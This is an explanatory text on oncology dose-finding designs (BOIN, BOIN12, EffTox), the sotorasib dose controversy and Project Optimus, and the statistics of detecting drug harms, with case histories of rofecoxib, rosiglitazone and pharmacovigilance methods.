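The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), which Liu and Yuan published in 2015, avoids assuming a curve. As *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model-Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* (2025) explains, investigators compare the observed DLT rate at the current dose with an interval fixed before the trial, chosen to make wrong decisions as rare as possible. They start with three hypotheses about the dose: its true rate is the target φ, a lower rate φ₁ at which patients are getting too little, or a higher rate φ₂ that is too toxic. The boundaries for moving up (λ_e) and moving down (λ_d) are

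λ_e = ln[(1 − φ₁)/(1 − φ)] / ln[φ(1 − φ₁)/(φ₁(1 − φ))]

λ_d = ln[(1 − φ)/(1 − φ₂)] / ln[φ₂(1 − φ)/(φ(1 − φ₂))]

Each boundary is the observed rate at which the results are equally likely under two neighbouring hypotheses. The usual choices for φ₁ and φ₂ are 0.6 and 1.4 times the target. With a target of 30%, the boundaries are 23.6% and 35.8%, however many patients have received the dose. The trial moves to a higher dose after one DLT in six patients (17%), stays at the same dose after two (33%), and moves to a lower dose after three (50%). A trial team can print these decisions on a card before the first patient arrives, which is harder in a CRM trial.

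### Drugs whose effect levels off

Both methods find the MTD more reliably than the 3+3 rule, but the MTD is the best dose only if benefit keeps rising up to it. Many newer cancer drugs block one protein, and once nearly all of that protein is blocked, a higher dose can add little benefit. The hypothetical drug described earlier binds its target 100 times as strongly as it binds a protein in the heart. Doubling its concentration from 9 to 18 units raises occupancy of the target only from 90% to 95%, but nearly doubles occupancy of the heart protein, from 8% to 15%.

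The range of doses with similar benefit can be very wide. *Reducing Drug Toxicity and Costs Through Off-Label Dosing* (Ratain, 2025) cites a trial in advanced kidney cancer of nivolumab, an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours. Patients received 0.3, 2 or 10 mg per kilogram every three weeks, and neither survival nor the time before the cancer grew differed significantly between the groups.

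Patients also take these drugs for much longer than a course of chemotherapy, often for months or years. Someone who could put up with diarrhoea for six weeks may give up a daily tablet that causes it, even if the tablet was controlling the cancer. Researchers therefore look for an optimal biological dose (OBD), the dose with the best balance of activity and toxicity, which may be well below the MTD. But in January 2021, The ASCO Post's *Empowering the FDA to Require Dose Optimization of All New Oncology Drugs* stated that the vast majority of cancer drugs other than biologics were still developed and approved at the MTD.

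### Sotorasib

That article's latest example was sotorasib, a tablet from Amgen for lung cancers with the KRAS G12C mutation. KRAS is the protein whose mutations make cetuximab useless in bowel cancer. Researchers had tried for about four decades to block it directly, but its smooth surface offers few places for a drug to bind. The G12C mutation adds a cysteine, an amino acid to which sotorasib attaches permanently, locking the protein in its inactive state. About 13% of patients with the main types of non-small cell lung cancer have this mutation.

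In phase 1, Amgen tested daily doses of 180, 360, 720 and 960 mg. According to Healio's *Improving dose optimization in oncology* (2021), the company guided the escalation with a Bayesian logistic regression model, which is related to the CRM. *Dose Optimization in Oncology Drug Development* reports that no patient had a DLT at any dose, so the trial did not find an MTD. Amgen took forward the highest dose it had tested, 960 mg.

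Tumours had shrunk at every dose. *Selective KRAS G12C inhibitors in non-small cell lung cancer* gives early results for 59 lung cancer patients, 19 of whom had a response, meaning their tumours had shrunk by at least a standard amount. Of the 34 patients on 960 mg, 12 responded (35%). That leaves 7 responses among the 25 patients on lower doses (28%). These groups were far too small to show whether 960 mg worked better.

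Blood tests gave a stronger reason to doubt the 960 mg dose of sotorasib. According to *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents*, the gut can absorb only a limited amount of the drug, and patients had similar amounts in their blood at any dose from 180 to 960 mg. Patients on 960 mg had to swallow eight tablets a day.

Amgen applied for approval in December 2020, based on a trial without a control group in which 36% of patients responded, for a median of 10 months. The usual chemotherapy, docetaxel, had a historical response rate of about 12%. In May 2021, FDA granted accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence such as tumour shrinkage, provided it later confirms the benefit. The agency also required a randomised comparison of 960 mg with a lower daily dose (FDA, 2023).

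Hochmair, Vermaelen and colleagues report that comparison in *Sotorasib (960 mg or 240 mg) once daily*. Patients and doctors knew which dose each patient was taking, and the trial was too small to test formally which dose was better. The last row of the table, on severe toxicity, comes from *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents*.

| | 960 mg | 240 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 104 | 105 |
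| Tumour response | 32.7% | 24.8% |
| Median time until the cancer grew or the patient died | 5.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Median survival | 13.0 months | 11.7 months |
| Diarrhoea | 39.4% | 31.7% |
| Nausea | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| Raised liver enzyme ALT | 14.4% | 17.3% |
| Severe toxicity | 35.6% | 19.3% |

The dose was four times as high, but total exposure and peak concentration in the blood were only 1.3 times as high.

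People who have studied these results disagree about which dose is better. Hochmair told a cancer congress that 960 mg had the better balance of benefit and risk, and Healio's *Higher sotorasib dose reduces risk for death in KRAS-mutant lung cancer* (2023) reported a 25% lower risk of death at that dose. Ratain considers the approved dose excessive. He points out that the survival difference was not statistically significant, while the increase in severe treatment-related events was.

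The results support his view of the strength of the evidence. For tumour response, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 percentage points in favour of 240 mg to 20 points in favour of 960 mg. For severe toxicity, the interval runs from 4 to 28 points higher with 960 mg. The trial therefore establishes the extra harm of the higher dose much better than any extra benefit. It also doesn't show that the two doses work equally well, so a patient who cares most about survival could reasonably choose the higher dose on the chance that it helps.

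In CodeBreaK 200, a separate trial intended to confirm the benefit, investigators randomly assigned 345 patients to docetaxel or 960 mg of sotorasib. Sotorasib delayed cancer growth by a median of five weeks, less than the six weeks between scans. Slides from the FDA show no difference in survival. They also show that 23 of the 174 patients assigned to docetaxel never took it, compared with 2 of the 171 assigned to sotorasib, probably because many had joined the trial hoping for the new drug. An advisory committee voted 10 to 2 that the results could not be interpreted reliably, according to Healio's *FDA panel* (2023).

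In December 2023, FDA declined to give sotorasib full approval. Amgen (2023) announced that the agency wanted another confirmatory trial by February 2028, but that it had accepted the dose comparison as complete and left the dose at 960 mg. Ranganathan, Prasad and Olivier called the affair a regulatory failure in the title of their 2024 article *The fate of sotorasib*.

Amgen's best evidence for the higher dose comes from bowel cancer. In the CodeBreaK 300 trial, patients received sotorasib (960 mg or 240 mg) with panitumumab, which blocks EGFR, or standard treatment. According to Amgen's *FDA APPROVES LUMAKRAS® (SOTORASIB) IN COMBINATION WITH VECTIBIX® (PANITUMUMAB)* (2025), the median time until the cancer grew or the patient died was 5.6 months with the 960 mg combination and 2 months with standard treatment. The 240 mg combination was not significantly better than standard treatment.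 This suggests that the lower dose is weaker, but a significant result for only one dose does not prove that the doses differ, especially with only about 53 patients in each group.

The company also has a financial interest in the answer. In *Amgen plows ahead with costly, highly toxic cancer dosing despite FDA challenge* (2024), KFF Health News calculated that keeping the higher dose protected 75% of the drug's revenue, which had been nearly $200 million in the United States the year before. Ratain told the outlet that FDA lacked the authority to stop patients getting excess doses. He has since suggested that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, could pay for no more than an average of 240 mg a day.

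### Project Optimus

In 2021, FDA's cancer centre launched Project Optimus to make companies settle the dose before approval. The agency's page, *Project Optimus*, argues that methods designed for chemotherapy leave the doses of targeted drugs poorly studied. Patients may then suffer more toxicity for no extra benefit or stop taking a drug that was helping them. Some are left with lasting damage that rules out their next treatment.

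FDA's final guidance followed in August 2024. Shah's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* describes how it changes the steps of dose-finding. Traditionally, a company treated a few patients at each dose, watched them briefly for DLTs and took the MTD straight into the trial for approval. Under the guidance, escalation only identifies a range of promising doses. The company then randomly assigns patients with one type of cancer to two or more of those doses, and tests the best one against standard treatment in the final trial.

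The guidance recommends that companies choose between the doses using all the evidence, including blood levels, tumour response and how each varies with dose. It also recommends that they count milder symptoms that make a drug hard to live with. Sotorasib's label, for example, recommends a lower dose for diarrhoea only if it is grade 3 or 4, but Ratain argues that even moderate (grade 2) diarrhoea makes normal life nearly impossible. A trial that counted only DLTs would usually leave out grade 2 diarrhoea.

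Project Optimus's guidance is nonbinding, as *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development* points out, so *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* goes too far in describing the project as mandating randomised dose comparisons. Companies still have good reason to follow the guidance, because the agency that issued it also decides whether to approve their drugs.

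The DESTINY-Lung02 trial made such a comparison for trastuzumab deruxtecan, an antibody that carries a chemotherapy drug to tumour cells. Patients with lung cancer received either 5.4 or 6.4 mg per kilogram every three weeks. Shah reports tumour responses in 58% of 52 patients on the lower dose and 43% of 28 on the higher one. Lung inflammation, which can be fatal with this drug, affected 6% of patients on the lower dose and 14% on the higher one, while 8% and 16%, respectively, stopped treatment. The difference in response could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the higher dose worked better, so the lower one was the obvious choice. With sotorasib, one dose had the better response rate and the other had less toxicity, so someone had to decide how much added toxicity the better response rate would justify.

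### Scoring response and toxicity together

Some trial designs make this trade-off explicit and use it to choose the dose while the trial is running. BOIN12, an extension of BOIN, gives each patient a score based on whether the tumour responded and whether the patient had a serious toxicity. Response without toxicity scores 100, and toxicity without response scores 0. Before the trial, the investigators choose scores between these for the other two outcomes.

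In this invented example, 40% of patients respond at the lower dose and 10% have toxicity. At the higher dose, 45% respond and 30% have toxicity. Response and toxicity are assumed to be independent in the table. A patient who has both is given a score of 60, and a patient who has neither is given a score of 40.

| Patient's result | Score | Lower dose | Higher dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response, no toxicity | 100 | 36% | 31.5% |
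| Response and toxicity | 60 | 4% | 13.5% |
| Neither | 40 | 54% | 38.5% |
| Toxicity, no response | 0 | 6% | 16.5% |
| Average score | | 60 | 55 |

A trial designed to find the MTD with a target toxicity rate of 30% would select the higher dose, but BOIN12 would select the lower one because five more responses per hundred patients do not outweigh twenty more toxicities.

These particular scores have a property that is easy to miss. Toxicity costs 40 points whether or not the tumour responds (from 100 to 60, or from 40 to 0), and a response adds 60 points whether or not there is toxicity. The average score is therefore

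40 + 60 × response rate − 40 × toxicity rate

The average score depends only on the response rate and the toxicity rate. If these rates stayed the same but every patient with toxicity on the lower dose had also responded, the table would look different but the average would still be 60. The design seems to judge each patient's whole result, but with these scores it uses only information that two separate endpoints could provide.

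That changes if the investigators decide that toxicity matters less to patients whose tumours respond, and raise the score for having both response and toxicity from 60 to 80. Suppose 40% of patients respond and 30% have toxicity. The average score is 58 if all the toxicity occurs in responders and 52 if none of it does, so the two rates no longer determine the score. Net treatment benefit, which compares pairs of patients on their outcomes, can also depend on whether response and toxicity occur in the same patients.

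BOIN12 moves to a lower dose if toxicity exceeds BOIN's upper boundary. Otherwise, it compares the current dose with its neighbours and gives the next group the one with the best estimated score. *Statistical Operating Characteristics of Current Early Phase Dose Finding Designs* (2024) describes an extra rule meant to stop early bad luck at a good dose from leaving the trial stuck at a mediocre one. If at least nine patients have had the current dose, its toxicity is acceptable and no one has had the next dose up, the trial moves up to that dose. At the end, the investigators estimate the MTD and then choose the dose with the best score among those that are safe enough.

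EffTox, an older design that Thall and Cook introduced in 2004, estimates a curve for response and another for toxicity, then scores each dose on the two rates. A common version of the score is

desirability = 1 − [((1 − E)/(1 − E*))^r + (T/T*)^r]^(1/r)

E and T are the response and toxicity rates at the dose. E* is the lowest response rate the doctors would accept if the drug caused no toxicity, and T* is the highest toxicity rate they would accept if every patient responded. The number r sets the shape of the trade-off. When r is 1, the score adds up like the invented scores above. When r is larger, each extra toxicity lowers the score more as toxicity becomes more common. With E* at 25%, T* at 60% and r at 2, the lower dose in the example scores 0.18 and the higher dose 0.11, so EffTox would also choose the lower dose.

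The scores in BOIN12 involve opinion. *Estimands for Early Phase Dose Optimization Trials in Oncology* (2025) notes that experts can heavily influence the two middle scores, and that the right values depend on the disease. Choosing an MTD also involves an opinion, since it gives benefit no weight and treats a higher dose as better as long as it stays under the toxicity limit. Explicit scores at least let readers check how much the chosen dose depends on them.

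With severe toxicity as the harm, the invented scores for sotorasib average 45.4 at 960 mg and 47.2 at 240 mg, which is close to a tie. The higher dose added about 8 responses and 16 severe toxicities per hundred patients, so it scores higher only if avoiding one severe toxicity is worth less than about half of one response. Doctors and patients could reasonably disagree about that. The calculation also leaves out survival, and with such small groups the real rates could favour either dose.

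### Small trials, delay and late toxicity

A randomised comparison of doses is usually too small to detect a modest loss of benefit. A trial would need about 500 patients on each dose to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference in tumour response as large as the one seen between the sotorasib doses. If companies routinely choose the lower dose because a trial of 100 patients found no significant difference, some patients will get a less effective dose.

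FDA replies that the comparison does not have to be conclusive by itself. Riviere and colleagues explain that, under the agency's 2023 draft guidance, the randomised stage must be large enough to give useful information about each dose, but not to formally test efficacy. Investigators can combine that information with tumour scans and blood levels from earlier patients. This reply is convincing when a drug's effect has clearly levelled off and a lower dose gives nearly the same exposure. It is weaker when the evidence on exposure is thin. Blood levels can also mislead, because very sick patients may both clear some drugs faster and die sooner.

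Companies also worry about cost and delay. An extra randomised stage may add months to the development of a drug for patients who have little time to live. Shah answers that correcting a dose after approval takes even longer, and that a well-chosen dose speeds up later trials in other cancers and in combinations. The sotorasib comparison supports her first point, because its results appeared in November 2023, two and a half years after approval. Companies can also save time by backfilling, or adding patients to lower doses that have already proved tolerable while escalation continues at higher doses.

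Late toxicity is a problem for all these designs, including those that also score benefit. Suppose a dose has an 8% chance of causing a serious toxicity in each monthly cycle. A 3+3 trial that counts only first-month toxicities would judge the dose safe enough to escalate 94% of the time. After six months, however, 39% of patients would have had at least one serious toxicity.

Watching every patient for six months before treating the next group would make dose escalation very slow. Several designs therefore let the trial continue by counting partial follow-up, so a patient who has gone three of the six months without toxicity counts as half a patient without toxicity. This works less well if toxicity tends to occur near the end of the six months, because the early months are then counted as evidence of safety even though patients were least at risk during them.

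Some harms will still be found only after approval. *TODO* lists ceritinib, cabazitaxel and gemtuzumab ozogamicin among the cancer drugs whose doses changed after they reached the market. Doctors also lower doses for individual patients. *Real-world palbociclib dose modifications and clinical outcomes* cites a 2020 survey of more than 1,200 people with advanced breast cancer, 86% of whom had experienced at least one significant side effect. Doctors had reduced the dose for 46% of them, and most of those patients felt better as a result.

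The same paper reports that reducing the dose of palbociclib, a breast cancer drug, did not make it less effective in routine care. But patients who do well stay on a drug longer and so have more time to have their dose reduced, which can make lower doses look better than they are. Randomly assigning patients to doses avoids this bias.

### What sponsors do now

Companies were slow to give up the 3+3 rule. Rogatko and colleagues (2007) examined 1,235 phase 1 cancer trials published between 1991 and 2006 and found that only 20 followed one of the newer statistical designs, even though the CRM was more than fifteen years old by then.

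Project Optimus seems to have had a faster effect. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* states that under 20% of early cancer trial protocols had a formal plan for optimising the dose in 2021, and that a majority did by 2024. It gives no citation for these figures. It also credits the rise to guidance that FDA finalised only in August 2024, so most of the change must have come from the project's launch in 2021 or the draft guidance in 2023. Having a plan in the protocol also doesn't show that the company compared the doses properly or chose the better one.

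Riviere and colleagues reviewed 722 papers on dose-finding published between January 1990 and September 2025, of which 491 proposed a new design. Of these designs, 59.3% chose the dose on toxicity alone, although designs that also use benefit have become more common since about 2010. Statisticians had proposed 86 designs with randomisation and many that deal with late toxicity, often long before the FDA asked for them. A lack of suitable methods therefore does not explain why so many companies kept using the maximum tolerated dose.

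FDA recommends considering patients' own reports of their symptoms when selecting a dose, but methods for doing so are still scarce. Only four of the 491 designs used them to choose the dose, and all four were meant to find the MTD.

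## Why trials detect benefit better than rare harm

A company normally enrols enough patients in its final trials to show the expected benefit. A useful drug helps many of the people who take it, but its worst harm may affect one in a thousand or fewer. A trial large enough to show the benefit can therefore be far too small to reveal the harm.

### Sample size and the rule of three

A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a difference of a given size really exists. Planners usually aim for at least 80%. With two equal arms and the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each arm is roughly

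n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true event rates in the two arms, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the power. The formula divides by (p₁ − p₂)², so detecting a small difference in the rate of a rare event requires a very large trial.

| True rates in the two arms | Patients needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 20% and 15% | about 900 |
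| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 |
| 1 and 2 per 1,000 | about 23,500 |
| 1 and 2 per 10,000 | about 235,000 |

A trial needs about 900 patients per arm to show that a new drug cuts deaths from 20% to 15%. If the same drug doubles the risk of liver failure from 1 to 2 per 1,000, a trial of that size will have about one case in the control arm and two in the drug arm. For the difference to be statistically significant, there would have to be six cases in the drug arm and none in the control arm, or a wider gap, and the chance of that is below 1%.

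Often a trial has no cases at all. If each patient has a probability p of the event, the chance that none of n patients has it is (1 − p)^n. The highest risk still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So

highest plausible risk ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report no complications. It works for more than about 30 patients. After 3,000 patients without a case, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, so the drug could harm a thousand people if a million took it. The rule also covers only the period in which investigators followed the patients, so a six-month trial without a case provides little information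 about the third year of treatment.

### Non-significant results and non-inferiority margins

In a hypothetical trial, ten patients in each arm have a heart attack. The relative risk is 1.0, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 2.40, so the drug might more than double the risk. The difference is not statistically significant, but that is no evidence of safety. A company that reported only significant differences could make almost any drug look safe by running small trials.

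A non-inferiority test removes that advantage. Analysts assume at the start that the drug raises the risk by at least a set margin, and the company has to disprove this by showing that the upper end of the confidence interval is below the margin. With a margin of 1.8, the trial fails even though each arm had ten heart attacks.

The test depends on the number of events more than the number of patients. If the drug has no effect on the risk, the total number of events needed for 80% power is about

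4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln margin)²

A margin of 1.8 requires about 91 events, and a margin of 1.3 requires about 456. If 2% of patients have a heart attack or stroke each year, 456 events take nearly 23,000 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient followed for a year).

Someone has to choose the margin, and a drug can pass the test and still be harmful. If 2% of patients have an event each year, a 30% increase would mean six more events per 1,000 patients every year. A harmful drug can also pass because patients who stop taking it make the two arms more alike.

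### False alarms

Trials can also suggest harms that don't exist. If investigators compare 200 kinds of adverse event in a trial of a harmless drug, about ten will differ significantly by chance, five of them to the drug's disadvantage. (The number is lower if many of the events are too rare to reach significance.)

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to limit false alarms, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. The stricter threshold also makes real harms harder to detect. With 200 comparisons it is 0.025%, and a trial needs about 61,000 patients per arm instead of 23,500 to detect a rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000.

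A second trial is a better way to screen out chance findings. Among 200 kinds of event, a harmless drug will produce about five unfavourable differences in one trial, but on average only 0.125 will appear in both of two independent trials. Analysts can also check whether the event becomes more common at higher doses and whether the drug's mechanism would explain it. FDA advises companies to consider how precisely a trial will measure any serious risk they anticipate when they decide how many patients to enrol.

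### Rofecoxib

Older painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, while blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers. Merck's rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, blocks only COX-2 and was meant to avoid causing ulcers.

In the VIGOR trial, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or rofecoxib, with rofecoxib given at twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported 2.1 ulcers, bleeds and similar events per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 4.5 on naproxen. The two drugs worked equally well against the arthritis. Unusually, the trial's primary endpoint was a harm, so the investigators had enrolled enough patients to measure it.

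The investigators had not planned a separate analysis of heart attacks or other cardiovascular events, though independent committees reviewed these events for use in a later pooled analysis. Twenty patients on rofecoxib and four on naproxen had a heart attack, a relative risk of 5.00 (95% confidence interval 1.68 to 20.13). If the two drugs carried the same risk, chance would produce a gap at least that wide in about one in 650 trials. That would be strong evidence for an endpoint named in advance, but it would not have been statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for 200 comparisons. The investigators still had reason to take the difference seriously. They had collected the cardiovascular data because they knew that naproxen hinders clotting and rofecoxib doesn't.

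The article presented the result as a benefit of naproxen. VIGOR had no placebo arm, so it could not rule out this explanation. But naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, and aspirin prevents about a third at most. The article also stated that the difference in heart attacks was not significant among patients who had no medical reason to take aspirin.

Three of the twenty heart attacks were missing from the article. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005, *Expression of Concern*) wrote that at least two of the article's authors had known about them more than four months before publication. The authors replied that the three heart attacks came after the cut-off date for cardiovascular events. But that date was a month before the cut-off for stomach and bowel events, so the trial counted the expected benefit for longer than the unexpected harm. All three patients were in the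 group with no reason to take aspirin, where the count rose from 9 to 12, against 4 on naproxen. The difference was still not significant, but the confidence interval extended to almost thirteen times the risk on naproxen.

The placebo comparison came from APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib prevents new bowel polyps. The drug did reduce them, according to NEJM Clinician. But Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* that 46 of 1,287 patients on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. The relative risk was 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11). The investigators stopped the trial on 30 September 2004, two months before its planned end, and Merck withdrew the drug.

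Merck had set up the trial to study polyps, and the drug had been on sale for five years by the time the trial revealed the risk. Topol (2004), in *Failing the Public Health*, wrote that the risk came to light "only by happenstance", in a trial that excluded anyone with cardiovascular disease. This is partly unfair, because the investigators had planned to monitor cardiovascular events, and 8% to 9% of the patients had a history of disease in their arteries.

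Merck then argued that the danger began only after 18 months of use, because the article reported similar event rates in the two arms up to that point. This repeated the mistake of treating a small number of events as evidence of safety. The article also reported that heart failure and related conditions became more common on rofecoxib after about five months. The journal corrected the claim in 2006, and NEJM Clinician (2006) quotes the journal's statistical consultant, who concluded that the data could not show a shorter course to be safe. According to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction* (2006), the correction undermined a central part of Merck's defence against thousands of lawsuits. In 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of them. A longer follow-up, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), found 59 heart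 attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on the drug and 34 on placebo, with no clear change in the relative risk over time.

### Rosiglitazone

The FDA approved rosiglitazone (Avandia) in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. A trial of a few hundred patients can show that effect within six months, but very few of those patients will have a heart attack in that time.

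*Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) therefore combined 42 trials. In these trials, 15,560 patients took regimens with rosiglitazone and 12,283 took regimens without it (Tanne, *Study indicates diabetes drug linked to cardiovascular death*). The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with rosiglitazone, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.03 to 1.98 (Kazi, 2007, *Rosiglitazone and implications for pharmacovigilance*). For cardiovascular death, the odds ratio was 1.64 (confidence interval 0.98 to 2.74).

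Adding up the patients from all the trials gives the opposite impression, with 86 heart attacks on rosiglitazone (0.55%) and 72 in the control groups (0.59%). One long trial, in which heart attacks were fairly common, had twice as many control patients as rosiglitazone patients, which inflated the control total. Nissen and Wolski avoided this problem by comparing the groups within each trial before combining the results. Even so, a few wrongly classified cases could have changed their conclusion, because the lower end of the confidence interval was barely above 1 and most of the trials had not been designed to find heart attacks.

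The RECORD trial was already testing the drug's cardiovascular safety in 4,447 patients, with a non-inferiority margin of 1.20. In the final results, published in 2009, 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 on other diabetes drugs were hospitalized or died from cardiovascular causes over five and a half years, a hazard ratio of 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16). This met the non-inferiority margin, but the hazard ratio for heart attacks alone was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63), so the trial could neither confirm nor rule out a 43% increase. Heart failure, a known risk of the drug, was about twice as common. Doctors and patients also knew which treatment each patient was taking, and an FDA reviewer argued that this had affected which events the investigators reported.

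In 2010 European regulators suspended rosiglitazone, and FDA restricted it to patients who could not control their diabetes with other drugs. After researchers at Duke University reclassified RECORD's events and reached much the same result, FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013, but by then few doctors prescribed the drug.

The affair had a larger effect on other diabetes drugs. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) asked companies to show, before approval, that the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the cardiovascular risk ratio was below 1.8. If that limit was between 1.3 and 1.8, they generally had to run another trial after approval to bring it below 1.3. A best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper limit under 1.8, because an interval that narrow would mean the drug almost certainly raised the risk. FDA also wanted older and sicker patients in the trials,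 partly because they have more cardiovascular events.

FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) reports that by March 2020 none of the resulting trials had found an increased risk of ischaemic events, such as heart attacks, and some had found a reduced risk. A trial of empagliflozin, for example, found 38% fewer cardiovascular deaths among patients taking it. The trials could also reveal other harms. One found that saxagliptin increased hospital admissions for heart failure by 27%.

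FDA withdrew the 2008 demand and proposed minimum amounts of safety data instead, including 4,000 patient-years on the new drug in phase 3 and 500 patients treated for at least two years. This is a weaker test for heart attacks. If the control group had the same exposure and 2% of patients in each group had an event each year, the upper end of the interval would be about 1.36. If none of the 500 patients had a particular harm, its two-year risk could still be as high as 6 in 1,000, by the rule of three. The clean record of the earlier trials supports asking for less, although companies may have dropped riskier drugs because they expected those drugs to fail the old test.

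### Surveillance after approval

Once a drug is on sale, more people may take it in a month than took it in all its trials. Monitoring drugs for harm at this stage is called pharmacovigilance. Its oldest method is the spontaneous report, in which a doctor or patient who suspects a drug of causing harm tells the regulator or the manufacturer.

A regulator's database contains millions of such reports but no count of the people who took each drug, so analysts cannot calculate a risk from it. Instead they check whether an event makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. In an invented database:

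| | Liver failure | Other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Liver failure makes up 4% of the new drug's reports and 0.5% of reports for other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is 4/0.5, or 8. Analysts commonly investigate a ratio of at least 2 if it is based on at least three reports.

The ratio depends on how often people report each reaction, so a ratio of 8 doesn't mean that the drug multiplies the risk by eight. If a news story about a rash brought in another 1,500 reports on the same drug, liver failure would fall to 1% of its reports and the ratio to 2, although the risk had not changed. Publicity about liver failure would push the ratio up. Most adverse reactions also go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found a median underreporting rate of 94%.

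Spontaneous reports work best for events that are rare without the drug. Doctors usually attribute heart attacks to age, smoking or cholesterol, so they may report few of them even when a drug doubles the risk.

Record-based systems don't depend on anyone suspecting the drug. FDA's Sentinel system, which grew out of a 2007 law, uses insurance claims and medical records covering many millions of people. Insurers and health systems keep their own data, run a program that FDA sends them, and return summary results. FDA can then compare event rates between people who started one drug and people who started another.

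The anticoagulant dabigatran shows the strengths and weaknesses of both methods. After its approval in 2010, FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Sentinel's pilot version found that bleeding was less common in new users of dabigatran than in those starting the older drug warfarin, which suggested that doctors had been quicker to report bleeding on the unfamiliar drug. But that analysis did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. A 2015 FDA study of about 134,000 Medicare patients, which made that adjustment, found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but 28% more major bleeding in the stomach and bowel.

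Researchers can adjust only for differences that appear in the records, and insurance claims seldom show whether someone smokes or takes aspirin bought without a prescription. Claims also omit symptoms that never lead to a doctor's visit. Bresalier and colleagues note that, before APPROVe, some observational studies of rofecoxib had found no added cardiovascular risk, some had found added risk only at high doses, and others had found it at ordinary doses.

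### How often serious risks appear later

New safety problems are common after approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs approved on early evidence between 2011 and 2020. FDA took safety action on 36 of them (69%), after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions added to the label's ordinary warnings. Six drugs received a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American label, and two left the market for safety reasons.

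*New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* found that 14 of 37 targeted cancer drugs received at least one new boxed warning after approval. For 31 of the 37, the number of boxed warnings did not change after the fifth year. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an estimate that drugs in general have a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal within 25 years, and that half of the new warnings come within seven years.

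These figures don't measure how often trials missed a harm they should have found. FDA may add a warning to every drug in a class because of evidence about one of them, or because doctors have begun to use a drug in sicker patients. A rarely used drug may have few warnings because there has been little chance to notice its harms. Still, some late discoveries are unavoidable when the original trials are small. If a cancer drug reaches the market after a trial of 100 patients, a fatal reaction that occurs in 3% of patients has about a 5% chance of not appearing in the trial, and one that occurs in 1% has a 37% chance.

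## Number needed to treat and number needed to harm

Even when researchers have reliably measured a drug's benefit and harm, a doctor has to compare the two for a particular patient. Percentages make this difficult, because a drug that "cuts strokes by 30%" may prevent many strokes or hardly any, depending on how common strokes were without it. The number needed to treat (NNT) is how many people must take a drug, over a stated time, for one more of them to benefit. The number needed to harm (NNH) is how many must take it for one more to be harmed. Laupacis, Sackett and Roberts introduced the NNT in *An Assessment of Clinically Useful Measures of the Consequences of Treatment* (1988).

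### Calculating the two numbers

Each number is the reciprocal of a difference between two risks:

NNT = 1 / (risk of the disease outcome without the drug − risk with it)

NNH = 1 / (risk of the harm with the drug − risk without it)

The difference in the first formula is the absolute risk reduction, and the one in the second is the absolute risk increase.

In a hypothetical five-year trial, 10% of patients on placebo have a stroke, compared with 7% of those on the drug. The drug also raises the rate of major bleeds from 2% to 3%. The NNT is 1/0.03, or about 33, and the NNH is 1/0.01, or 100. For every 1,000 people who take the drug, 30 fewer have a stroke and 10 more have a major bleed. In relative terms, the drug reduces strokes by 30% and increases major bleeds by 50%, which makes a fairly good balance of benefit and harm look unfavorable.

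Dividing the NNH by the NNT gives 3, a ratio doctors sometimes call the likelihood of being helped or harmed. The drug therefore prevents three strokes for each major bleed it causes. If these are the only two outcomes that matter, the benefit of treatment outweighs the harm as long as a bleed is less than three times as bad as a stroke. The trial can't show how bad each event is, so patients, or people deciding on their behalf, have to judge that.

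The NNH is often less certain than the NNT. Here, a trial would need nearly three times as many patients to detect the increase in bleeds as to detect the reduction in strokes.

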